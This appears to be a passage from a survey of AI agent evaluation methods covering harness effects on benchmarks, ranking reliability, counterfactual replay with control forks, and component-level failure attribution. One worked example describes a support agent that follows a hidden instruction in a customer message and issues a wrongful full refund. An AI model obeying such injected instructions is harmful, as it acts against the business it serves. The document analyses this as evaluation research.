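The same kind of design can cross models with whole harnesses. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both by direct call and in three harnesses. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, the second harness uses several agents, and the third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate calls and then combines the answers. The main study produced 60,112 scored outcomes.

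Compared with direct calls, ReAct and the multi-agent harness each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). On questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging these two results would give a 1-point gain and make the harness seem to have little effect.

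Gringras also reports that the choice of harness explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. Individual pass-or-fail outcomes vary so much that even useful effects explain only a small share of the variance. If about three quarters of answers pass, average changes of 0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points account for only about 0.5% of it. The reported share is therefore compatible with a 7-point drop from one harness. It also excludes the interactions.

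The map-reduce result also shows why switching the whole harness needs a closer look. The step that split the questions usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the separate calls received open-ended questions. In a follow-up, Gringras tested question format with a different harness, which gave three workers the full question and combined their answers. The table shows the number of passing answers out of 1,100.

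| Format | Direct call | Three workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice | 772 | 772 |
| Open-ended | 843 | 837 |

Changing the format raised the score by about 6 points under either arrangement, and the interaction was −6 answers, or −0.5 points. Part of the format effect may come from grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Based on the follow-up, lost answer options probably contributed to the map-reduce effect, but the follow-up couldn't measure how much because its harness never split a question.

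### A swing of four tasks

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, crossed three models with the four harnesses that come with tau-bench. Each combination attempted the same 15 retail tasks once, with these numbers solved:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot (with worked examples) | 11 | 8 | 9 |
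| Act (no written reasoning) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| ReAct | 8 | 7 | 6 |

GPT-4o had the largest difference between tool calling and ReAct, 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, or four tasks. It did better with tool calling on six tasks and better with ReAct on two (p = 0.29). When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with tool calling and changed nothing, it solved 13 tasks instead of 11, a difference half as large as GPT-4o's. They therefore present the matrix as a set of estimates, not as a test.

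The most consistent result is that ReAct was the worst harness for all three models. If the four harnesses were equally good, the same one would come last for all three models about one time in 16, ignoring ties. The apparent interactions between model and harness are weaker evidence. Sonnet's lead over Haiku was three tasks in the few-shot harness and one in each of the others, a difference of only two tasks.

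Zhang and colleagues also crossed harness with grader on their own data-collection benchmark. Its standard harness handled retries, duplicate records and submission, and its standard grader checked mainly the form of the answer. With that harness, seven models tied under both the standard grader and a grader that compared the records with the truth. When the models had to handle those tasks themselves, their accuracy ranged from 0 to 1. The standard grader also separated the models in this case, but inaccurately. It gave Llama 3.3 a score of 0.523 for submissions with no correct records. A grader's effect can depend on the harness, which is a good reason to keep the grader fixed or treat it as another factor in the experiment.

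### Three harnesses on GAIA

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a larger experiment with five models and three harnesses. One harness was ReAct, another made a plan and then carried it out, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The design called for each model to attempt 139 questions three times in each harness, for a total of 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished.

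The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It solved 56% with ReAct and 84% with the three-role harness. That gap excludes runs stopped by an error in the provider's interface, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14 points. The error involved fetching web pages and mainly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two structured harnesses. Excluding the runs may therefore change the mix of questions, while counting them as failures counts the provider's error against the harness.

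Starace tested for interaction by fitting one statistical model in which each harness has the same effect for every language model, and another in which its effect can vary. The second has eight extra terms, (3 − 1) × (5 − 1), and fitted much better, with chi-squared statistics of 81 to 122 depending on which runs were included. The test treats repeated attempts as more independent than they probably are. But even dividing the smallest statistic by three, as if the three attempts were one, would leave p below 0.001, so the harness effects differ between language models.

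Why they differ is less certain. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two harnesses had a web-search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that every comparison with ReAct mixes workflow and tools, so only the comparison between the two structured harnesses isolates their organization. The search tool also used each provider's own search service where one was available. The three-role harness's advantage over ReAct was clear only for Anthropic's models, and the cause could be Anthropic's search service as easily as the models' weights.

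### Scores from 51% to 100% in one harness

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) revised the benchmark and ran each of three models in three harnesses on 39 tasks. One harness was the vendor's own, Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for GPT-5.4.

| Model | Vendor's harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
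| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9–97.4% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

Opus 4.6 solved seven more tasks in CORE-Agent than in OpenCode, while GPT-5.4 solved thirteen fewer. The interaction, which is the difference between those two changes, is 20 tasks, or 51 percentage points. Reasoning settings vary across the table, and GPT-5.4 ran at high effort in OpenCode but medium in CORE-Agent. The lower effort is unlikely to explain much of its drop, because going from high to medium in Codex reduced its score by only one task.

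This result also matters for finding a neutral harness, because a harness from outside the model companies can evidently still suit one model far better than another. CORE-Agent uses smolagents, the library that Zhu and colleagues recommended for comparing models, but it adds its own tools and instructions, so the library may not be the cause of the difference.

Based on the transcripts, image reading is one part of the harness to investigate. GPT-5.4 read answers from images in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs. Across models, image reading usually worked after the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when the agent had abandoned that code. Ablating the image tool would show whether it caused the failures or whether the agent turned to it after something else had gone wrong.

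Nadgir and colleagues also report that Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks in each of two harnesses, OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but that the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. They conclude that harnesses change which tasks a model can solve. Supporting that conclusion would require rerunning the same harness unchanged, because two independent attempts with an 82.1% chance of success on every task would differ on about 11 or 12 tasks by luck alone.

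### How many harnesses a model ranking needs

Someone comparing models usually wants a ranking that would hold in other reasonable harnesses. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how well current leaderboards provide such a ranking. They analyzed 30,859 runs, mostly from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, and divided the variation in success into parts associated with models, harnesses, tasks and their interactions.

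Write V_M for the variance between models that persists across harnesses and tasks, V_MH for the model–harness interaction, V_MI for the model–task interaction, and V_R for the remainder. With h harnesses and n tasks, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark is

R = V_M / [V_M + V_MI/n + V_MH/h + V_R/(n · h)]

The value ranges from 0, when the comparison is all noise, to 1, when it has none. The formula omits differences in average harness quality because they affect every model equally. Adding tasks shrinks the two terms that contain n but does not change V_MH/h. If V_MH is as large as V_M and the benchmark uses two harnesses, even infinitely many tasks can't raise the reliability above 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67. With eight harnesses, the limit is 0.89.

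Estimated reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of fixed pairings of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models themselves. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, and on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, only from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would help more for a ranking across many kinds of work, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

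These figures rest on only two or three harnesses for each of the nine benchmarks, and not every model ran in each harness. The programming benchmark USACO has 13 models, two harnesses and 14 pairings, so only one model ran in both. On the small version of SWE-bench Verified, only two did. Those two benchmarks therefore provide almost no direct evidence about the model–harness interaction, and the estimates depend heavily on the statistical assumptions. Even on Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval for the agreement between two harnesses' rankings is 0.004 to 0.577. The leaderboard also has few repeated runs of the same model, harness and task, so Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate the three-way interaction from the variation between reruns.

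The formula itself is sound. It implies that, to rank models, an evaluator with two harnesses and hundreds of tasks should usually add a third harness before adding more tasks.

### Changing weights and harness together or in turn

Some agents revise both their weights and their harness from experience. Xiao and colleagues list HarnessX among the systems that do this by a set procedure. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) instead froze the weights while a program revised the prompts, tools, memory and control flow. They point out that every gain then comes from the harness.

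Freezing the model's weights ensures that only the harness changes, but the harness edits still form a bundle, and their gain needs the same statistical checks as any other. On 41 new terminal tasks, the revised DarwinX harness raised the score by 7.3 points, to 68.3%. With one attempt per task, that is a net gain of three tasks, and McNemar's exact test can't give a p-value below 0.25 for a gain that small. The harness gained 7.7 points on the larger Terminal-Bench 2.1 set, but DarwinX had also used those tasks to choose the harness.

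To improve both parts, a system could alternate between training the weights with the harness frozen and revising the harness with the weights frozen. Each phase changes only one part, so comparing the agents before and after it isolates the effect of that change. The effects still depend on the order of the phases, as they do in a release history.

Alternating between harness and weight updates can also reject changes that would help in combination. In Astra's AppWorld run, revising the harness after the first round of training lowered the number of tasks solved from 35 to 34. A procedure that accepts only immediate improvements would have discarded the revision and never reached the 42 tasks solved after retraining. A difference of one task is well within noise, but the example shows why one might propose a new harness and new weights as a package. The package's score doesn't show how much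 each part contributed, though.

If the evaluator saves the old and new versions of each part, they can complete the two-by-two table after a joint update by testing the new weights in the old harness and the old weights in the new harness. The developer can still accept or reject the update as a whole.

### Separating text updates from weight updates

*Trace Evolution Bench* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ranks text updates, such as revised instructions or stored lessons, separately from updates to model weights, because training weights uses a different kind of budget. This prevents an unfair comparison, but it doesn't measure how the two kinds of update interact. The main experiments cover only text updates.

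Their other safeguard is a control agent that never changes. Each updating agent takes one test before its first update and one after each of three rounds. The control takes the same four tests, and the gap between its best and worst scores is the noise band. The benchmark then calculates

Excess = (last − first score of the updating agent) − (last − first score of the control)

and credits the update only if the excess is larger than the band.

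On 40 coding tasks, the unchanged DeepSeek V4 Pro agent had bands of 7.5, 5.0 and 12.5 points in three series of tests. Each series included three update methods, and seven of the nine results exceeded the band for their series. With GLM and MiniMax models, only three of the 15 usable results exceeded their bands.

The seven successes are weaker evidence than they seem. The control declined in all three DeepSeek series, by 7.5, 2.5 and 10.0 points, and subtracting a decline adds to the excess. An updating agent therefore exceeded the band if it gained more than 0 points in the first series or more than 2.5 in either of the others. If Li and colleagues had compared the raw gains with the same bands, three of the nine would have exceeded them. All three methods in a series also share one control, so an unlucky final test of that control raises the excess for all three.

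An update with no effect would exceed the band and pass this test about 15% of the time, according to a rough calculation that treats the scores as independent draws from a normal distribution. The excess combines four noisy scores, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single score, while the range of four scores averages about 2.1 times a single score's standard deviation. Testing the first and last versions of the updating agent several times each, and comparing them with the average of all the control's tests, would make much better use of the unchanged control.

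## Counterfactual replay from a saved step

The experiments so far run every configuration from the first step and compare average scores, so they can't show whether a particular failed run would have succeeded if, say, a stronger model had taken over at step 20. In counterfactual replay, the evaluator tests this directly by restoring the run as it stood at that step, changing one thing, and rerunning the rest of the task. Each continuation from a restored state is called a fork.

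### The procedure

1. Choose the step by a rule set in advance, such as 30% of the way through each run.
2. Restore the environment and the message history as they stood just before that step.
3. Change one thing, such as the model, an instruction or a tool's result.
4. Run the agent to the end of the task, several times from the same restored state.
5. Run an equal number of control forks, in which nothing changes.
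6. Subtract the control forks' average grade from the changed forks' average grade.

Control forks matter because the original run is only one of many ways the task could have gone from that step. Suppose a run failed, a new model taking over at step 20 succeeds in 6 of 10 forks, and the old model succeeds in 5 of 10 control forks (invented numbers). The new model's estimated effect is only 10 percentage points, and most of its apparent rescue of the run is luck. Developers mostly replay failures, and some of those would succeed on a second attempt with no change, so comparing forks with the original failure makes almost any change look useful. The 10-point estimate also has a standard error of 22 points, which is why most studies pool forks from many runs.

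*Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), requires that any fixed sequence of actions lead to the same distribution of results from the state restored in step 2 as from the original state. An earlier section covered how to check this. Meeting the requirement makes the comparison fair, but *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) warns that a fork does not prove causation by itself, and that a study must still state its controls, repeats and possible confounders.

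Forks take a lot of computation because each one executes the rest of a task. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* used them to train a coding model, and adding up to four forks per run raised the computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours for the same number of ordinary runs. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses less computation to diagnose context problems. It samples only the next action, several times from the original context and several times from an edited one. This can show that an edit changes the agent's decision, but not whether the new decision would have made the task succeed.

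Giving changed and control forks the same random numbers can reduce the noise, because chance then affects both in the same way. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) does this with the Gumbel-max method. For every possible token, the program draws a random number, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest sum. When the same numbers are reused with an edited prompt, the program picks the same token unless the edit shifts the probabilities far enough. The method requires control over the sampling program, which users of hosted models usually lack. It also helps less once the two replies differ in length, because the same numbers then apply to unrelated words.

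### Why a logged continuation stops being valid

Log stitching is a much cheaper alternative that takes the recorded steps up to the change and fills in the rest from existing logs. It comes from research on model routers, programs that choose which model handles each request. To score a router on single questions, a benchmark can look up the answer the chosen model gave earlier. This is sound because the question is the same whichever model answers it.

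In an agent run, however, each action determines what the agent sees next. Suppose the old model opened a file at step 21 and the log records its contents. If the new model runs the tests at step 21 instead, the log contains no test output to give it. The rest of the log describes a situation the new model never reached.

A web agent's path can change within a single step. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the first action an agent had chosen and compared the new run with the original. At the next step, the new run picked the same page element as the original only 28% of the time. By then, the two runs were on pages with a word overlap of 0.52, where identical pages score 1. The comparison had no control forks, so chance may account for some of the difference.

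### The Replay Gap

*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this divergence with control forks. The experiment used mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified with two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, both at temperature zero. One model ran each task to the end. Gonuguntla's program then forked this base run at 30% and 70% of its length. For each fork, it started a fresh container, re-executed the recorded commands, and gave the recorded conversation to the model that would continue the run. At each point, one fork continued with the other model and a control fork continued with the original model.

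Six rounds of 30 tasks, with three rounds for each direction of the swap, produced about 900 runs, including 358 swaps and 359 control forks. The restoration appears to have worked well, since only one of 11,702 re-executed commands returned a different success or error code from the original.

Gonuguntla compared the commands after each fork with the rest of the base run using two measures, edit distance and valid share. The edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of commands into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. It is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The valid share is the portion of the base run's remaining commands that the fork repeats before the first difference. Up to that point, a log of the base run would still describe the fork correctly.

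| Swap and fork point | Edit distance, control | Edit distance, swap | Valid share, control | Valid share, swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B to 14B, at 30% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| 4B to 14B, at 70% | 0.49 | 0.75 | 62.7% | 34.4% |
| 14B to 4B, at 30% | 0.23 | 0.90 | 73.8% | 8.0% |
| 14B to 4B, at 70% | 0.16 | 0.61 | 85.8% | 39.4% |

Edit distance was 0.25 to 0.66 higher for swaps than for their matched controls, and all four confidence intervals exclude zero. After an early swap, at most 8% of the logged steps were still valid. About three quarters of the early swaps differed from the log in the first command, compared with 35% of early control forks with the 4B model and 6% with the 14B model.

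Over 90% of the 4B model's control forks departed from the base run, even at temperature zero, so its logs are a poor guide to what even the same model would do again. This noise may also make the effect of upgrading look smaller than it is. Edit distance can't exceed 1, so from a control distance of 0.67 it could rise by at most 0.33, and the early upgrade raised it by 0.27. The two models also ran at different numerical precision, so comparing upgrades with downgrades partly compares the serving setups.

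Both measures require commands to match exactly, so a model that prints the same file with a different option counts as having diverged, even though it gets the same information. The low valid shares are therefore strong evidence that the new model issues different commands, but much weaker evidence that it reaches a different result.

The evidence that swaps change results is thin because it comes from only three tasks. Five swaps changed whether the agent solved the task, while none of the 359 control forks did. Upgrades led the agent to solve two tasks that the small model had failed, and a downgrade led it to fail one that the large model had solved. An exact test on these three tasks, all of which changed in the swap forks and none in the controls, gives a p-value of 0.25.

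Gonuguntla also tested whether log stitching could predict results. For each swap, the stitching program looked up the new model's result in its own complete run of the task and predicted the same result. Its predictions matched the executed forks 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. The program predicted failure for all three upgrades that solved their tasks, and its only two predictions of success were for upgrades that failed. Predicting failure every time would have produced two fewer errors.

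This count is weaker evidence against the predictions than it seems, because successes were so rare that two predictions of success placed at random would also have missed all three real ones about 97% of the time. The result is consistent with the new model's own log containing no useful information about the swap, but five cases can't establish that in general. A comparison of the submitted code is more informative. The predicted patches had an average similarity of 0.00 to 0.11 to the patches that the swaps produced, compared with 0.31 to 0.53 between a model's base run and its own control forks.

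The most serious limitation is that the base agents solved only 0% to 3% of their tasks. The models were small, the context window held 28,000 tokens, and each run stopped after 50 steps. Capable agents often fix the same bug in different ways, so their logs might predict success far better than they predict commands. Gonuguntla acknowledges that the experiment does not show that log-based benchmarks rank routers in the wrong order, and proposes testing this with stronger agents.

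### Reweighting logs instead of replaying them

Importance weighting tries to correct logs for the difference between the old and new agents. It gives more weight to logged runs that the new agent would have been likely to produce. For a run with actions a_1 to a_T, the weight is

W = [π_new(a_1 | s_1) / π_old(a_1 | s_1)] · … · [π_new(a_T | s_T) / π_old(a_T | s_T)]

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability that an agent takes action a_t after everything it has seen up to step t. The average of W times the grade is then an unbiased estimate of the new agent's expected score, provided the old agent sometimes takes every action that the new one might take.

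The estimate becomes unreliable over many steps because W multiplies one ratio per step. Suppose the old agent picks between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new agent picks them with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Each ratio is then 1.4 or 0.6. After 50 steps, most weights are close to zero and a few are very large, so a handful of runs determines the estimate. A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged runs by the average squared weight, which here is 1.16^50, or about 1,700. By that rule, 1,700 logged runs carry about as much information as a single run of the new agent.

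Agents write free text, so they have far more than two options per step. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) simulated how often an old policy's logs contain text typical of a new policy, using exact probabilities to rule out errors in the weights. For moderately different policies, this coverage fell from above 0.8 for sequences of 25 tokens to below 0.01 for 400 tokens, and an agent run can easily contain tens of thousands of tokens.

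*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that when the old agent never takes an action, the estimate may not approach the right answer however many logs the evaluator adds, because no logged run shows what follows from that action. An update that adds a tool always creates this problem, since the old agent could not call the tool.

The probabilities are also hard to compute, because many different replies can lead a harness to execute the same command, and the exact probability of the command is the sum over all of them. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) calls this sum intractable, and its weighting-based baselines use the probability of the logged command's text instead. Better estimators may make more use of logs, but someone would have to check them against executed forks, as Gonuguntla points out.

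### Causal Agent Replay

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, provides a formal account of replay and an open-source program that carries it out. The account treats a run as a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each produced from earlier ones by a fixed mechanism and some chance. The variables at each step are the context that the model receives, the action it draws and the observation that the environment returns. At the end, an outcome function chosen by the user gives the run a score between 0 and 1. An intervention sets one variable by hand and lets everything after it follow as usual. The program has five:

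| Intervention at step k | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Resample | the same model draws its action again from the same state |
| Action | the evaluator dictates the action |
| Observation | the evaluator replaces the tool's result |
| Context | the evaluator edits the message history |
| Policy | a different model takes over from step k onward |

The policy intervention is the model swap that *The Replay Gap* tested. None of the five interventions quite matches adding a new tool or a new retry rule. Replacing one observation changes a tool's result once, whereas an updated tool would return different results for the rest of the run.

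Shah uses resampling, which changes no component, to find the decision that a bad outcome depended on. For each step, the program keeps the recorded actions before it, resamples the step, and runs the agent forward many times to see how often the bad outcome recurs.

The difficulty is that drawing an early step again also means drawing every later step again. One of Shah's examples is a support agent that reads a customer message containing the hidden instruction to issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, and then issues the refund. Suppose that the decision goes wrong 30% of the time and that nothing else in the run is uncertain (the probabilities are invented):

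| Step drawn again | Chance of a wrongful refund | Drop from the observed run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| Deciding to refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 points |

The harmless lookup seems to matter as much as the decision because every run forked from the lookup makes the decision again. Shah therefore locates the cause at the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Here that step is the decision, after which the outcome is fixed.

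The step this rule picks depends on the number of forks. If the agent had a 5% chance of stopping just before it issued the refund, 20 forks would usually be too few to detect that effect, and the rule would still pick the decision. Several hundred forks would be enough to detect it, and the rule would then pick the last step, although the decision matters far more. Requiring a minimum effect size as well would avoid this.

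Testing steps one at a time also fails when a bad outcome needs two mistakes. Shah handles this case with Shapley values, treating each step of the run as a player. For a set S of steps, the value v(S) is the chance of the bad outcome when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the model resamples the actions at all other steps.

In one test, the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong, and a third step was irrelevant. The reported total effect of 0.91 implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Redrawing one step while the other mistake stays in place lowers the chance of a bad outcome from 1 to 0.3, a drop of 0.7. If the other step has already been redrawn, the chance falls only from 0.3 to 0.09, a drop of 0.21. The Shapley value averages the two drops, which gives 0.455 for each step. The program's estimates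 were 0.44 and 0.45 for these steps and about 0 for the third, which match the correct values within sampling error.

Shah validated both estimators only on small synthetic models with known answers, such as a three-step model in which the middle step was decisive. Any useful estimator must pass such tests, but real runs pose problems that these models leave out. Shapley values require keeping a late action while resampling earlier ones, and in a real run the late action may no longer make sense. For example, an instruction to edit line 404 of a file means little if the new run never created that file. The method also requires a lot of computation. In a 50-step run, each ordering of the steps requires 51 values of v(S), or 510 forks at ten forks per value, and the method averages over many orderings. Tools with real side effects are out of scope, and Shah's demonstrations use simulated ones.

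### Using replay to check a prediction

If replaying every change is impractical, an evaluator can train a model to predict the effects and replay only a sample to check it. *TRACER* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) does this for an agent that answers business questions at a large e-commerce company. When the conversation grows too long, a learned policy sets how much of each tool output to keep. A second model predicts how much extra work trimming a particular output will cause later, counting repeated tool calls and extra tokens.

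To test those predictions, the TRACER team restored saved states and ran the agent forward under two conditions. In one, the policy trimmed every output as it had chosen to. In the other, it kept one output in full and trimmed the rest as before. Each comparison used three pairs of runs with shared seeds, and the measured effect was

ΔC = (1/3) · Σ over the three seeds of [cost with the output trimmed − cost with it kept in full]

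The predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean identical order. They agreed in direction in 84% of cases, and the predictor found 82% of the outputs that ranked in the top three by measured cost. The predictions are accurate enough to rank tool outputs roughly, but not to replace replay where a single effect matters.

The shared seeds probably removed less noise than intended, because the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hosted model, and according to the paper's appendix, seeds can't make remote models deterministic. With only three pairs per effect, chance could still strongly affect the measured values. Such noise normally weakens a correlation, so the predictor may be better than 0.66 suggests. Running pairs in which both agents trimmed the outputs identically would have measured this noise. The 84% is also hard to judge without knowing how often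 trimming raised the cost, because a predictor that always predicted a higher cost might have scored nearly as well.

### What a mid-run change measures

A mid-run swap has a narrower meaning than the model effect defined at the start of this report. Write h_k for everything that the old agent has done and seen before step k, and V(m | h_k) for the expected grade if model m continues from there. The swap estimates

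the average of V(m′ | h_k) − V(m | h_k) over the old agent's histories

which is the effect of using the new model from step k onward, given the old model's work up to then. When k is the first step, this is the same as the effect of using the new model from the start. Later on, the two can differ because the new model would have explored other files, made other edits and built up another conversation. The swap also covers only runs that last until step k, which tend to be the harder tasks.

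In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with agents that solve most of their tasks. They ran two pairs of models on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent and switched from the weaker to the stronger model after a preset number of steps, testing seven switch points. About 5% of the weaker model's own runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended by the earliest switch point, and about half by the latest. The table shows average success rates on tasks that were still running at the switch.

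| Condition | Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model throughout | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Switch, keeping the full conversation | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Switch, keeping only the file edits | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Stronger model throughout | 79.2% | 83.7% |

Using the stronger model from the start added 18.5 and 25.0 points, but switching to it mid-run with the full conversation added only 8.5 and 8.8. Treating the mid-run gain as the effect of the model would underestimate that effect by more than half. Similarly, the weaker models lowered scores by 21.2 and 22.2 points when used from the start, but by only 10.2 and 4.8 points when they took over the stronger model's work.

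Ganz and colleagues ran each task only once per condition, but the gaps between the mid-run and full effects are large and appear in both model families. The size of the gap depends on the kind of task. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, switching from the weaker to the stronger GPT model mid-run recovered 95.8% of the difference between them. Search results found by the weaker model may be more useful to the model that takes over than half-finished code.

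The row with only the file edits differs from the weaker model's ordinary run in both the model and the history, so it doesn't prove that the old conversation holds the new model back. Because the study never tests how the weaker model continues without its own conversation, the results can't show whether a fresh start would have helped that model too.

Editing the history can also affect what the fork measures. If an agent deletes an important file by mistake at step 12, an evaluator might remove the deletion from the conversation but leave the file missing. This fork estimates how much the agent's knowledge of the mistake matters when the file is already gone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that this combination of a clean history and a damaged environment may never occur in a real run. Estimating the full effect of the mistake requires forking before step 12 or repairing both the history and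 the files.

Under some conditions, mid-run effects do add up to the effect of a change over the whole run. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, prove this for context compression, a workflow rule that replaces a long history with a summary. They forked AppWorld runs at each compression and continued nine times with the full history and nine times with the summary, with no further compression in either case. The harm H_t of a compression at step t is the expected success rate with the full history minus the rate with the summary. Their result is

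score with compression − score without it = −(expected sum of H_t over all compressions in a run)

For example, suppose an agent would succeed 80% of the time without compression, and the first summary lowers its chances to 75%. Until the next compression, the agent behaves exactly like one that never compresses again, so its chances remain 75% on average. If the second summary lowers them to 60%, the two drops of 5 and 15 percentage points add up to the total drop of 20.

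Most compressions did little harm. Of 197 compressions in 82 runs, only 11 lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. In the 15 runs that had failed, 43 of the 67 compressions made no difference, 20 lowered the success rate and four raised it. A small change at a single compression means little, since one extra success in nine attempts shifts the rate by 11 percentage points. But noise alone would be unlikely to produce a split as uneven as 20 to 4.

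The same reasoning applies to a new model, but evaluators would have to fork from the new model's runs instead of the old model's, as they usually do. At every step, they would compare the score when the old model takes over just before the new model's action with the score when it takes over just after. Adding up those differences gives the effect of using the new model from the start. For most evaluators, running both models from the first step and comparing their scores takes much less compute.

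## Replaying failures to find the responsible component

Replacing one action in a failed run can show where the run could still have succeeded, but not what the developer should change before the next run. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes 33 failures in which an agent needed information from images, such as a handwritten delivery date. In 17 of them, the agent never opened an attachment, and the run often succeeded after a correction made the agent look at it. To prevent the same failure in later runs, the developer has to change something that carries over to them, such as the instructions, the description of the image tool, the workflow or the model. An evaluator can test these repairs by replaying the failed task with a different version of one component, instead of replacing an action.

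### Sorting failures in a customer-service system

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts failures by component for the customer-service agent of Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by Meituan. The company wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own 31-billion-parameter model, which it trained repeatedly on the model's own failures. Training on every failure could teach the model to work around broken tools, so the system first tries to determine whether the model caused the failure.

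An outside language model inspects the conversations without seeing which model version produced them, and an independent reviewer has to confirm each suspected failure. For a confirmed failure, the system collects the full conversation, the tool results, the instructions and tool definitions in force, and any recent changes to them. It also records how well the training data covered similar situations and which version of the judge was used. It then looks for evidence of five kinds of cause:

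| Suspected cause | Evidence | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | the error recurs with the same instructions and working tools | train on a corrected decision |
| Instructions | they are wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | rewrite them |
| Tools, harness or routing | a tool definition doesn't match, or a call goes to the wrong place | repair the software |
| Judge | the verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | discard the label |
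| Infrastructure | a timeout, a missing file or a failed write | restore the service |

Where feasible, the system replays the case and varies the model, the instructions, and the tools or harness independently. A recent change to the instructions is not enough evidence that they caused the failure. If the system can't isolate the cause, it labels the case "multiple causes" or "unknown" and keeps it out of training.

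After five rounds of training, 1.97% of test conversations (11 of 559) had a confirmed failure, down from 6.42%. GPT-5.4's rate was 4.60%. The share of simulated tasks handled correctly rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, still below GPT-5.4's 96.8%. Customer satisfaction went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above, a lead that is not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

These results suggest that the whole process works, but they provide little evidence about the attribution step. Jiang and colleagues don't report how accurate that step is or how often replay was feasible, and they didn't compare training on sorted failures with training on all failures. Engineers also changed the harness between versions, so the trend over the five rounds doesn't measure the effect of training alone. The satisfaction comparisons avoid this problem because both models ran in the same harness at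 the same time.

One of their confirmed failures shows how hard it can be to assign a failure to one component. A customer asked about an order from one restaurant, but the order lookup tool returned an older order from another, and the model reported on that one. When the customer corrected it, the model acknowledged the mistake, but the tool returned the old order again and the customer received a confirmation card for it. The instructions required the agent to ask for the right order and not reuse the old result. Either a working tool or a model that followed the instructions would probably have prevented the failure.

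CARE's rule assigns a failure to the earliest defect. If the tool's first wrong result counts as a defect, engineers should repair the tool, even though the model made mistakes afterwards. Jiang and colleagues don't report which component the system identified as responsible in this case.

### Two repairs that both work

Replay can't always identify the responsible component. In a hypothetical example, a customer asks an agent to change a delivery address, but the agent misreads an ambiguous tool description and cancels the order. The evaluator replays the task 20 times with each of the four combinations of old or new model and old or new tool description.

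| Model | Tool description | Successful replays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 1 of 20 |
| New | Old | 18 of 20 |
| Old | New | 18 of 20 |
| New | New | 19 of 20 |

Either the new model or the new description is enough to fix the failure. A team that tested only one of them would measure its effect correctly but blame whichever component it had replaced. The failure is common only when the old model is used with the old description, so neither is the sole cause. By the earlier formulas, the interaction is 95 − 90 − 90 + 5 = −80 points, and the Shapley value of each repair is 45 points.

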